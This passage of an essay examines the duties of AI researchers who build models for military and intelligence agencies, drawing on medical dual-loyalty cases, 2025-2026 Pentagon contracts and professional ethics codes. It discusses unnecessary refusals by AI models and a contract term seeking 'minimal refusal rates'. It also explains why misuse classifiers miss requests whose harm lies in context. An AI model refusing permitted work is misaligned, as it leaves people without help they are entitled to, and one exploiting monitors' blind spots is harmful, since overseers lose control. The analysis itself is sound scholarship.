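| Safeguard | What it depended on | Where this was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | A specific act to refuse, and an employer or association that supports refusal | The feeding teams at Guantánamo |
| Role separation | A known patient, and records that stay with those who treat him | The Guantánamo clinic |
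| Health ministry control | A doctor willing to use the independence, and guards who let patients through | Port Elizabeth in 1977 |
| Licensing discipline | A licence to lose, evidence that complainants can obtain, and a body that counts the work as part of the profession | New York, in Leso's case |
| Professional ban | A clear rule, and an agency that needs licensed staff or wants to protect them | Not yet tested against a government determined to use psychologists |
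| Refusal in service | Knowing what the task is, and protection from indirect punishment | The threat to the Navy nurse's clearance |
| Outside inspection | Access to every site, and private talks with detainees | The CIA's secret prisons |
| Documentation of injuries | A body to examine, soon enough, and an examiner independent of the police | Official examinations in Mexico |

Some of these conditions depend on one another. The South African council could discipline Lang and Tucker because an inquest had questioned them in public, and the inquest could challenge their account because pathologists had examined Biko's body. His family knew that he was dead and whose custody he had died in. When someone is held in a secret prison, the relatives may know neither of these things, in which case no one can file the complaint that starts the process.

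## What do AI researchers do for military and intelligence agencies?

AI researchers' work for armies and intelligence agencies is also secretive, and for years outsiders knew little about it beyond press releases. More became public in 2026, mostly because a news site sued to see the contracts and the Department of Defense had a dispute with one of its suppliers.

### The 2025 prototype contracts

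The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys AI for the armed forces and helps them use it. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies would develop what CDAO (2025) called "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The work covered combat and intelligence as well as office systems.

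OpenAI's contract had been public since June. Officials told the trade news site DefenseScoop at the time that access to "top tier talent" from such companies was critical, so the department wanted the researchers as well as the software.

The early work was smaller than the $200 million figure suggests. By March 2026 the department had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI under this contract, the journalist Jack Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. The procurement database HigherGov lists an extension to June 2027, with the value still just under $2 million. Poulson also found a larger payment of $3.5 million from US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. HigherGov dates that one-year contract to October 2025 and lists its subject as "AI platform training", which apparently means teaching staff to use AI. So for a while the military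 seems to have committed more money to OpenAI's teaching than to its prototypes.

### What the released documents describe

The Intercept sued for the contract papers with help from a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that all four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The department may give the companies benchmark datasets (sets of test problems for scoring a model) and may brief them on military missions and threats. The companies brief the department on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings are classified.

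A researcher can learn a good deal from a benchmark about how the military intends to use a model. If the benchmark consists of intercepted messages that the model must sort by urgency, the researcher who raises the score knows that the model will help someone decide which messages to read first, but doesn't learn whose messages those will be.

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also agreed to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis with military staff. Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI". The department hoped this contact would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In practice, that means trying a model on a military problem, finding where it fails and retraining it, much as the companies do for other customers.

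The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the forecasting. The department could hardly do without the companies' forecasts, since they know the most about their unreleased models. But a company that hopes to sell the next model has a reason to describe its risks in a way that doesn't put the customer off, and the department is now less able to check. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf pointed out that the department had recently halved its office for operational testing. She also thought that proper testing usually takes much longer than these contracts allowed.

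An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for the closest contact between engineers and the military. The company will place engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region such as the Middle East. An engineer there would work every day beside the officers who want the model to perform well, much as Tucker worked beside the police.

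Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that under these terms engineers work "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The released passages do provide for close cooperation, but they show only what the two sides planned, not how many exercises took place or how many engineers went to a command. The list of tasks is also incomplete, because later versions of the contracts added products that the government blacked out.

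### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Washington Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government custom models for national security since June 2025. One of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's contract (P00003), lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must test, evaluate and refine for the department. The term covers models for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates".

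Whether OpenAI agreed to this is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* sets out the evidence:

1. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received carried a "draft" label.
2. In a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded version P00003.
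3. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Department of Defense in the lawsuit confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed version.
4. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to look into the matter.
5. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

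OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the department proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a spokesperson for the department, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Both denials fit the documents if two texts with the same number existed and the government released the wrong one. Freedom-of-information offices do make such mistakes. But the department's lawyer had checked and confirmed the document before withdrawing it, and neither side gave The Intercept the version that would settle the question. Bliss's statement is also narrower than Evans's, because it would still be true if an earlier contract had contained the clause and a later one had replaced it. The contract update of 27 February keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models,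 but the government blacked out everything beneath it. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI in a separate case over the use of its articles as training data, which it disclosed in its reporting.)

OpenAI says the department asked for such models, but it is less clear what the department meant. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably referred to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also describe a model that helps with ordinary military work but refuses to plan a massacre. The released text contains no target figure and no list of requests the model should accept.

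A refusal rate counts every refusal alike, so a researcher who has to minimise it gets the same credit for removing a justified refusal as for removing a silly one. To do better, the researcher would have to report justified and unjustified refusals separately. In a hospital, a doctor's profession would have rules for deciding which are which, but here the decision seems to fall to the researcher, the company and the customer.

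### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

The contract update of 27 February let the department use OpenAI's models on its classified networks, just after Anthropic had refused to agree to every lawful use of its own models there. The next day, OpenAI set out its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which ruled out three uses of its technology: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores. OpenAI relied on technical barriers and staff as well as the contract to enforce these limits.

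The main barrier to using OpenAI's models in a fully autonomous weapon is that they run only in the cloud. A user sends a request over the network to servers in a data centre, which send back an answer. OpenAI doesn't supply copies that could run without a connection on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone. The company argued that its models therefore could not power such a weapon.

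This is an obstacle to steering a missile in flight, where a lost connection would end the mission, but it does much less to limit the decisions people make before takeoff. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran in 2026, including to identify targets, which doesn't require a model on board an aircraft. OpenAI's models may also help control drones from a distance. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the company is on a team competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Its models would turn spoken orders into digital instructions. OpenAI said that this complied with its usage policy, presumably because a person still gives the order.

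Because requests pass through the cloud, OpenAI can also screen them. It kept control of what it calls the safety stack, which includes the model's trained refusals and separate classifiers. A classifier is usually a smaller model that scores a request or an answer for signs of a banned use. If the score is high enough, the system can block the answer or flag it for a person to read. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and said they would let it check independently that nobody crossed its limits.

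But a classifier can only detect misuse that is visible in what it reads. An analyst might paste in a thousand phone records and ask which numbers call one another most. The request would look the same whether the phones belonged to a foreign smuggling ring or to protesters in Ohio. To tell the difference, OpenAI's staff would need to know where the records came from and under what authority someone collected them. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't explain whether they can find this out, or who reads a flagged request on a classified network. The only remedy it mentions for a breach is ending the contract.

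The third element is the people OpenAI promised: cleared engineers to help the government on site, and cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend.) In weapons policy, a person in the loop normally has to approve each action before the machine takes it. OpenAI seems to mean something looser, since in its statement it describes these researchers as helping to "improve systems over time" and mentions no power to stop a use. It's unclear whether their presence restrains anyone, and the record of the consultation teams at Guantánamo isn't encouraging.

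OpenAI published part of the contract. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That prohibition applies only where those rules require human control, and the department writes some of them. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extract gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for the surveillance laws, so outsiders can't confirm the claim about those laws.

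After criticism, the two sides added wording on 2 March that bars the department from intentionally using the system for surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that it buys from companies. OpenAI also said it had been assured that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would not use its services without a new agreement. Poulson noticed that the company's contract with Cyber Command was active at the time. Cyber Command is a military command, so the assurance could still be accurate, but it is closely linked to the NSA. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both at once.

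Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* credited OpenAI with publishing more of its terms and asked for further details. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) was harsher and argued that the public simply had to trust OpenAI and the defence secretary. The released documents have done little to change that. The February update has a section headed "System Oversight" that might show how much the researchers can see, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received about Google and xAI, but that may mean little because it was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

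In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the law professor Jessica Tillipman (2026) called this way of governing AI "regulation by contract" and judged it flexible but inadequate. A practical drawback is that an engineer at a military command may not be allowed to read the full agreement that limits their work, whereas a military doctor can look up the Geneva Conventions.

### Eight companies on classified networks

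On 1 May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX (which owned xAI by then) and the startup Reflection (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The software company Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use".

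The companies will work at two security levels. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 holds information classified up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 supports "highly restricted data".

The eight companies do several different jobs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Reflection develops open models, and the military's own engineers can retrain the published weights without involving the developer. OpenAI's safeguards, by contrast, depend on requests being sent to the company's servers.

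Most military users reach these models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal for the Pentagon's three million or so service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and more than 1.3 million people had used it within five months. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The military version of ChatGPT is meant for documents used in planning, logistics and administration, and one suggested use was filling in travel forms. So a researcher who improves a model for the military may mostly save clerks time. But the same improvement may also reach a team that selects targets, where the stakes are higher.

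Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that by September about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the move was already complete on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders combine intelligence and pick targets. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster. Neither remark indicates how often the models are wrong, which matters most to people near a target.

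Maven also shows how far a developer can be from the result. A soldier uses Palantir's software, the software calls a model from another company, and the answer goes into a plan that several more people may change. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. An engineer who worked on the model two years earlier has little chance of finding out if the head of the company doesn't know.

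### Researchers who work for the state

Governments also employ AI researchers directly. Their work is harder to describe because agencies don't need outside contracts for work done by their own staff, and they publish little about it.

In the United States, the CDAO has both civilians and service members. A photograph in Vincent's article shows troops from its GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July 2026. The office also tests models. In a pilot announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried models on two jobs in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Unlike most AI researchers, these testers knew who a bad answer would hurt, because they treated such patients.

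The National Security Agency has had an AI Security Center since 2023. The center's public work is mostly defensive, such as advice on protecting models from theft and tampering. The agency says little publicly about how its researchers use AI on the communications it intercepts. Scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons work between government and industry, because contractors run these laboratories for the government. OpenAI has deployed models at three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, for scientific research and national security.

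A few people belong to a company and the army at once. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve set up Detachment 201, a unit for technology executives who serve part-time as advisers. Its first four members, all made lieutenant colonels, were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, who had earlier led research at OpenAI. Three days after they took the oath, the Defense Department's contract with OpenAI became public. No evidence links the two events, but the timing illustrates the problem of officers who owe obedience to the army and a duty to one of its suppliers, while neither role gives them a duty to the people a weapon might hit.

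Britain has divided the work between secret and more open bodies. GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency, published a paper on AI ethics in 2021 that gave examples such as tracing child abusers and mapping trafficking networks. GCHQ probably chose these examples because hardly anyone would object to them, so they may not be typical. The AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry. Its researchers test companies' models for dangerous abilities before release and publish some of the results, but they also work with defence and intelligence bodies. They answer to a civilian minister, somewhat like prison doctors employed by a health ministry.

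The best-documented case inside a signals-intelligence agency is that of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's eavesdropping branch. The Guardian and the magazine +972 reported in March 2025 that the unit had been building its own large language model. It trained the model on a huge collection of intercepted Arabic conversations, many between Palestinians in the occupied territories. Ordinary models had been trained mainly on written Arabic and performed poorly on phone conversations. After October 2023, reservists with civilian jobs at large American technology companies joined the unit and brought skills it lacked. The reporters could not establish whether the finished model had been used.

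These researchers were closer to the people affected than almost anyone at OpenAI or Google would be, because they could read or hear what Palestinians said to their families. This didn't stop the project, which is unsurprising because the unit exists to read other people's conversations. Knowing who is affected gives a researcher a reason to object, but Lang had a reason to object too.

Armies can sometimes adapt a company's model without its help. Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had described in a 2024 paper how they turned Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published, into a chatbot for military questions. Meta's terms banned military use and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the copy off.

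### What each task lets a researcher see

Five tasks are common in these programmes, and one researcher may do several of them. How much a researcher can see of the work's eventual use varies greatly.

1. **Adapting a model.** The researcher sees the training examples and the test scores, which reveal the kind of job the model will do. An engineer who trains a model to turn speech into drone commands knows that it will move drones. Where they go, and what they carry, is for someone else to decide later. A model built from surveillance, as in Unit 8200, reveals more, because the training data contains the people affected.

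2. **Lowering refusals.** To change a refusal rate, the researcher has to look at requests that the model declined, so this task gives an unusually clear idea of what the customer wants to ask. If officials wrote the requests, that idea is probably accurate. If the company invented them because the real ones were secret, it may be quite wrong. Once the new version is in service, the researcher can't tell from the lower rate who is asking or why.

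3. **Testing before release.** Testers often know a model's faults better than anyone else does. They can report that it misreads one name in fifty, for example, or invents a source when pressed. But they test on prepared cases, and may never hear whether a commander read the report or used the model anyway. A fault that matters little in a travel form could kill someone in Maven, so the tester also needs to know which of the two the model is for.

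4. **Running misuse detectors.** A cleared researcher with access to flagged requests could see actual use, which no other task at the company's end allows. The view is still partial. The detector passes on only what someone has taught it to recognise, and the software around the model may strip out the context, so that a target list arrives as a set of coordinates to rank. Nor does the researcher see what a user did with the answer. For OpenAI's system, it isn't publicly known whether staff can read the requests at all.

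5. **Supporting users on site.** The engineer in a headquarters sees the most. This person may know the users by name, watch them work and hear about the operation, which is close to what Burney and Leso could observe from beside an interrogation. The officers can still keep the engineer out of the room when they choose. The people at the other end of the operation remain out of sight, except perhaps on a screen.

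## To whom does an AI researcher owe a duty when there is no patient?

No one seems to have previously applied the medical idea of dual loyalty to AI researchers, so the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it to adopt doctors' safeguards.

The nearest published work, *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), describes AI researchers as "implicated subjects" in the harm that AI weapons do. The term comes from the scholar Michael Rothberg and covers people who help to sustain a harmful system, or benefit from it, without controlling it. The paper uses the term without assigning blame, and advises researchers to avoid military funding where they can and to organise with colleagues. Dual loyalty allows that the state may also have a good claim on the researcher, a possibility the paper mostly leaves out.

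### How AI research differs from medicine

Unlike a doctor, an AI researcher has nobody in their care, so there is no particular person whose needs they could learn and advocate for. But people also have duties to strangers. A driver must look out for pedestrians he doesn't know, and a brake manufacturer must consider the safety of people it will never deal with. These are duties to take care and not to wrong anyone. They require less than loyalty does, and an AI researcher can have them without having a patient.

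The lack of consent matters less than it seems, because many of the medical cases lacked it too. Biko, for example, did not choose Lang as his doctor. An agency can't ask people's permission to watch them without ruining the surveillance, but where consent is impossible, medical ethics usually requires others to do more, such as give a warning or arrange an independent review. The same reasoning would call for closer outside supervision of secret AI work, and it wouldn't excuse the researcher.

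Ethicists speak of the "problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible for it. Biko's doctors had this problem on a small scale, and the people who work on a model inside Palantir's Maven software have it on a large one. It mostly affects what each person can know, though distance from the harm can also be a convenient excuse. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia describe a study by Widder and colleagues of the Department of Defense's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Widder and colleagues concluded that the label "basic research" gave scientists moral shelter. Yet in some calls the department openly asked for projects that would train students "for the defense workforce", so even researchers far from any weapon could have learned the purpose from the grant announcement.

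The comparison with doctors is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A certificate of fitness for flogging has one use, but an engineer who improves a model's reasoning makes it better at both filling in travel forms and drawing up target lists. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) extends developers' moral responsibilities to civilian AI that others may use in conflict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in AI, and that researchers often don't know their work may affect combat. But if every general improvement counted as taking part in a war, hardly anyone could work in AI with a clear conscience, and the duty would give researchers no guidance. It makes more sense to attach the duty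 to particular tasks.

Companies already do something like this. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews with AI firms in which nearly everyone discussed ethics, but nobody called military use an absolute "deal breaker". One interviewee said they would probably draw the line at building things of "a uniquely military capability". That line works for software that aims a gun, but it works badly for a general-purpose model. Adapting such a model can still be a specifically military act, such as retraining a chatbot to answer targeting questions, even if the chatbot also has civilian uses.

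AI researchers also have no licence to lose. This affects enforcement more than the duty itself, since people can do wrong without a licence, and clinicians at Guantánamo did wrong despite having one. The lack of a licence is a bigger problem for Davis's argument that an employer who hires a professional accepts the profession's limits in advance, because an agency that hires an AI researcher may honestly not know of any such limits.

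The deepest difference between a prison and an army is that an army may lawfully kill people. A prison has no right to ruin a prisoner's health, but a soldier may shoot enemy soldiers who have done nothing more than serve. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, on fighters who have surrendered, and on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A military doctor also works for the army, but the law keeps the doctor's job separate from the killing. A researcher who adapts a targeting model is closer to a weapons designer. That researcher can't follow the rule "do no harm" and can at most avoid doing wrongful harm. Someone who thinks all killing in war is wrong will turn the work down.

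The comparison with doctors applies better to the pressures AI researchers face than to their duty, which needs a different account of whose interests they must weigh against the programme's.

### What the engineering and computing codes require

Engineers have long worked without patients. In *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, Schwartz (2017) contrasts them with doctors and lawyers, whose first duty is to a patient or client. An engineer's first duty is to protect the health, safety and welfare of the public, most of whom the engineer will never meet.

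Schwartz was general counsel of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The NSPE code, as revised in 2019, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They must also serve their employers as "faithful agents or trustees", so the code recognises both loyalties but puts the public first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Schwartz admits that wording of this kind gives no clear guidance on whom to tell.

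The ranking suits bridges, because the client and the public both want a bridge to stay up. It is harder to apply to a missile, which is meant to hurt people, and the code has no special rule for weapons. The code also has limited force. Engineers can lose their licence for signing plans outside their competence, but American companies can generally employ unlicensed engineers to design their products, and few AI researchers have ever signed plans as licensed engineers.

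The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, dealt with weapons more directly when it rewrote its code. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), the ACM wanted to put computer workers on a par with doctors, lawyers and other professionals who have their own codes. Under the adopted code (ACM, 2018), the public good is "the paramount consideration" and professionals should avoid harm.

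*ACM Code of Ethics*, an article by the code's drafters in Communications of the ACM, describes the argument over that principle. Some people objected that it clashed with military and police work, where some systems are meant to cause harm. The drafters changed the guidance so that those responsible for such a system must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified", and must minimise it. The code doesn't explain what would justify the harm, so researchers have to make that case themselves. The requirement is still useful because it gives them grounds to raise the question when their colleagues are discussing only the deadline.

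The drafters also explained that "the public" means all affected people. On that reading, a family living beside a target belongs to the public as much as the voters who paid for the aircraft.

In one draft of the code, professionals "must always support the public good". The final preamble only describes what they "should" do. The final code keeps "must" for some narrower duties. Professionals must report major risks, for example, and must obey the law and their employer's policies unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to. The drafters had a sensible reason to prefer "should", because principles can conflict, and someone who broke one for a good reason would otherwise violate the code. But a manager who wants a task done could point out that the code uses "must" for following the employer's policies and only "should" for supporting the public good.

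In 2022, ACM's enforcement rules allowed penalties only against members, and the heaviest was expulsion. ACM could also stop a member from publishing in its journals, which might worry an academic more. It could decline any complaint, and ordinarily would not pursue one without enough factual detail, which a complaint about classified work would probably lack.

An engineer could follow the ACM code exactly and still lose in court, as ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons illustrates. In it, a fictional defence contractor agrees, after secret meetings with several governments, to give its robots lethal responses. Some of its engineers resign and plan to speak out, and the contractor sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM judges that the engineers would be right to speak, but also that the lawsuit is justified and that they must accept the consequences.

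### Anthropologists in the Human Terrain System

Like AI researchers, anthropologists are not licensed, and their association had to decide how to respond when the US Army began recruiting them. The Army's Human Terrain System put small teams of soldiers and civilian social scientists into combat brigades to explain the local population to commanders. The first team arrived in the Afghan province of Khost on 7 February 2007, according to Sims's *The Human Terrain System*, a history published by the US Army War College.

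The programme had a humane justification, since soldiers who understand a village may shoot fewer of its residents. David Matsuda, an anthropologist who went to Baghdad with a combat brigade, helped soldiers understand Iraqi clans, parties and militias. According to Times Higher Education's *The support troops are getting flak*, he accepted some of the critics' concerns and dismissed others as kneejerk.

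In October 2007, the American Anthropological Association (2007) disapproved of the Human Terrain System, which placed anthropologists with US military units. Its code of ethics required anthropologists not to harm the people they study, and its board thought the job made this duty very hard to keep. Anthropologists working among soldiers could not always make clear who they were, and villagers could not freely refuse to talk to them. What the anthropologists learned might help commanders choose targets, even if the anthropologists acted in good faith. For example, a chart of family ties made to settle a land dispute could also help an intelligence officer find somebody's brother.

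The board objected to these conditions more than to the employer. A special commission of the American Anthropological Association, reporting at about the same time, neither endorsed nor opposed work with security agencies in general. *Anthropology Association Condemns Work with U.S. Counterinsurgency* (Stein, 2009) quotes the commission's later report on the programme, which was much firmer. The commission saw a "significant likelihood" that military intelligence would use the teams' data in some way. It said that when the military sets the research task in a war zone, without outside review and in a potentially coercive setting, the work is no longer "a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology".

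The programme nevertheless ran until 2014. The association could not suspend anyone's right to practise, and the Army didn't strictly need anthropologists. Sims records that the Army had always planned to hire several kinds of social scientist. David Zacharias, who managed the recruitment contract, told him that anthropologists were harder to find, "so it turned into a social science hunt". Many recruits were unsuitable, and Zacharias said he could name more failed teams than successful ones. Sims blames hasty expansion and careless hiring, so it is hard to tell how much damage the association's disapproval did.

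If one discipline refuses to work with an agency, the agency may recruit from another. AI researchers might have more influence than anthropologists had, because far fewer people can train a leading model, and officials have called access to such people critical. But the anthropologists could recognise their duty more easily, because they had sat and talked with the people they might harm. Outside units like Israel's Unit 8200, few AI researchers encounter the people they might harm, even in their data.

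### Lawyers who advise security agencies

A government lawyer's client is the agency, and the lawyer's advice to it may hurt strangers. AI researchers are in a similar position, except that lawyers are licensed and have a well-established duty to give their clients independent advice.

*The Ethical Midfield in Artificial Intelligence* (Ivey, 2020) draws lessons for AI from what happened to this duty after 2001. Ivey, a US Navy commander, describes the pressure on lawyers to "get to yes". Treaties banned torture without exception, so Justice Department lawyers narrowed its definition. Under their memos of August 2002, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, and mental harm counted only if it lasted months or years. This definition excluded much of what the CIA wanted to do. Ivey advises lawyers to settle the meaning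 of terms and to tell clients obvious truths that others won't say.

"Minimal refusal rates", the phrase OpenAI denies having agreed to, could stretch in the same way if nobody settles its meaning first.

Ivey also quotes Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee in 2002 and had the opposite worry. He did not want lawyers who "say no to an otherwise legal operation just because it is easier". He had a point, because an unnecessary refusal also does harm, and the lawyer or engineer who refuses seldom suffers it.

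Discipline did little here, as with the psychologists. The Justice Department's ethics office found that two lawyers behind the memos had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled the finding in 2010 and called their work poor judgement. A colleague with authority was more effective. Jack Goldsmith took over the office that had issued the memos and withdrew the main one on torture in 2004. His duty was to give the government sound legal advice, and he could see that the memo was bad without having a relationship with any detainee.

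### Whose claims count, and for what

The soldiers who rely on a model are the nearest thing to patients, because they depend on the researcher's skill and usually can't check it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A researcher who knows about such a fault owes the soldiers a plain warning, just as Goldsmith owed the government an honest opinion. The warning usually helps civilians too, because a model that mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher may get the driver killed and miss the launcher. But the interests of soldiers and civilians can conflict, since a model that flags possible ambushes more readily may protect the patrol but lead to more farmers being shot.

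The people under surveillance or attack stand to lose the most and can't complain to anyone, but the researcher doesn't owe them loyalty. An enemy artillery commander, for example, would like the model to fail, but the researcher has no duty to make it fail. Civilians can still claim that nobody should attack them on a guess, and fighters can claim that nobody should kill them once they have surrendered. These claims are limits, much like the human rights that the Physicians for Human Rights working group placed ahead of any weighing of interests.

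The codes put the public first, but the public includes everyone else on the list, so a duty to the public can't settle a conflict between a patrol and a farmer. That duty is still a reason for the researcher to remember that the customer is only part of the public, even when the customer is a government that claims to speak for all of it.

### Defence as a duty to the public

Citizens need protection from other states as well as from their own, which medical writing on dual loyalty often treats as the source of the danger. Defence against other states has to be provided collectively, and AI researchers benefit from it along with everyone else. Someone who accepts that defence but refuses on principle to help provide it leaves the risk and the moral discomfort to other people.

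This has practical consequences in a country under attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that Russia has used large numbers of Lancet drones in Ukraine, reportedly with AI-based targeting. Russia would still have used them if Ukrainian engineers had refused to work on AI weapons. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's advice to avoid military work is of little use to an engineer in Kharkiv.

Refusing military work also raises the question of who should decide defence policy. In a democracy, voters choose the government that sets it, and legislatures and courts can check that government. AI company staff are unelected, yet if only a few hundred people can build the best models, their refusal could amount to a veto over a policy that millions voted for. People who would be alarmed if generals had such a veto have some reason to be alarmed here too.

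Staying away may also make the weapons worse. *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued for taking part just after Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which then used AI to classify images from drone footage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want researchers to help regulate military AI because armed forces say they lack the expertise, and the people best able to judge these systems are mostly absent. If careful researchers leave, less careful ones will do the testing. The case of Burney and Leso is a warning about this reasoning, but Gelles's case shows that it is sometimes correct.

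However, an elected government ran Guantánamo and the CIA's prisons. Voters can't authorise torture or approve a programme that officials hide from them, and the people near a foreign target have no vote. A duty to help defend one's country is also general, so people can meet it in different ways. Many democracies have excused conscientious objectors from combat, even in wartime, and given them other work.

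The argument therefore doesn't oblige a researcher to accept any particular task, but it does refute the idea that an ethical researcher should refuse military work by default. A lawful request from a democratic government deserves a presumption in its favour, and a researcher who declines should have a reason related to the task. The presumption is stronger when an attack is under way and few others have the skill. It is weaker when the work is kept secret from legislators and courts, because their supervision is much of what makes such a request legitimate. It never applies to a request to help attack civilians.

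### Degrees of complicity

Someone is complicit if they contribute to another's wrong and know about it, or are in a position to know. People who contribute to a model can therefore be complicit only if the army does something wrong with it, and some of them are then more to blame than others.

Some theories of responsibility do not distinguish between degrees of contribution. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal of distributed moral responsibility, which by default holds everyone who helped to cause an outcome fully responsible, whatever they intended. This may be a good way to make everybody repair a faulty system, but it is too blunt for an engineer deciding which job to turn down, because it treats the person who tuned the targeting model much like the person who improved its grammar.

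Knowledge makes the largest difference. The same paper accepts that a developer is less to blame for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen. That excuse does not cover a developer who chose not to look. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer who had skipped safety evaluations about as harshly as one who had ignored the results for profit. Their judgements don't establish what is right, but they seem reasonable. Lang, similarly, could not excuse himself by saying that he never asked about the bruise.

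**Closeness** to a wrong depends on how many other people's free decisions come between it and the work, and on how specifically the work serves it. An on-site engineer who sorts tonight's target list is very close. Automating a step doesn't move anyone further away. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that an AI system can take over the function of a human role but not its responsibility, which then falls on other people.

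**Replaceability** is whether the wrong would happen without this person. It deserves the least weight, because everyone in a large organisation can claim to be replaceable. Each member of a firing squad can correctly say that the prisoner would have died anyway. Replaceability matters more when refusing would delay or stop the wrong, because the person then has an extra reason to refuse.

### A request to refuse fewer targeting questions

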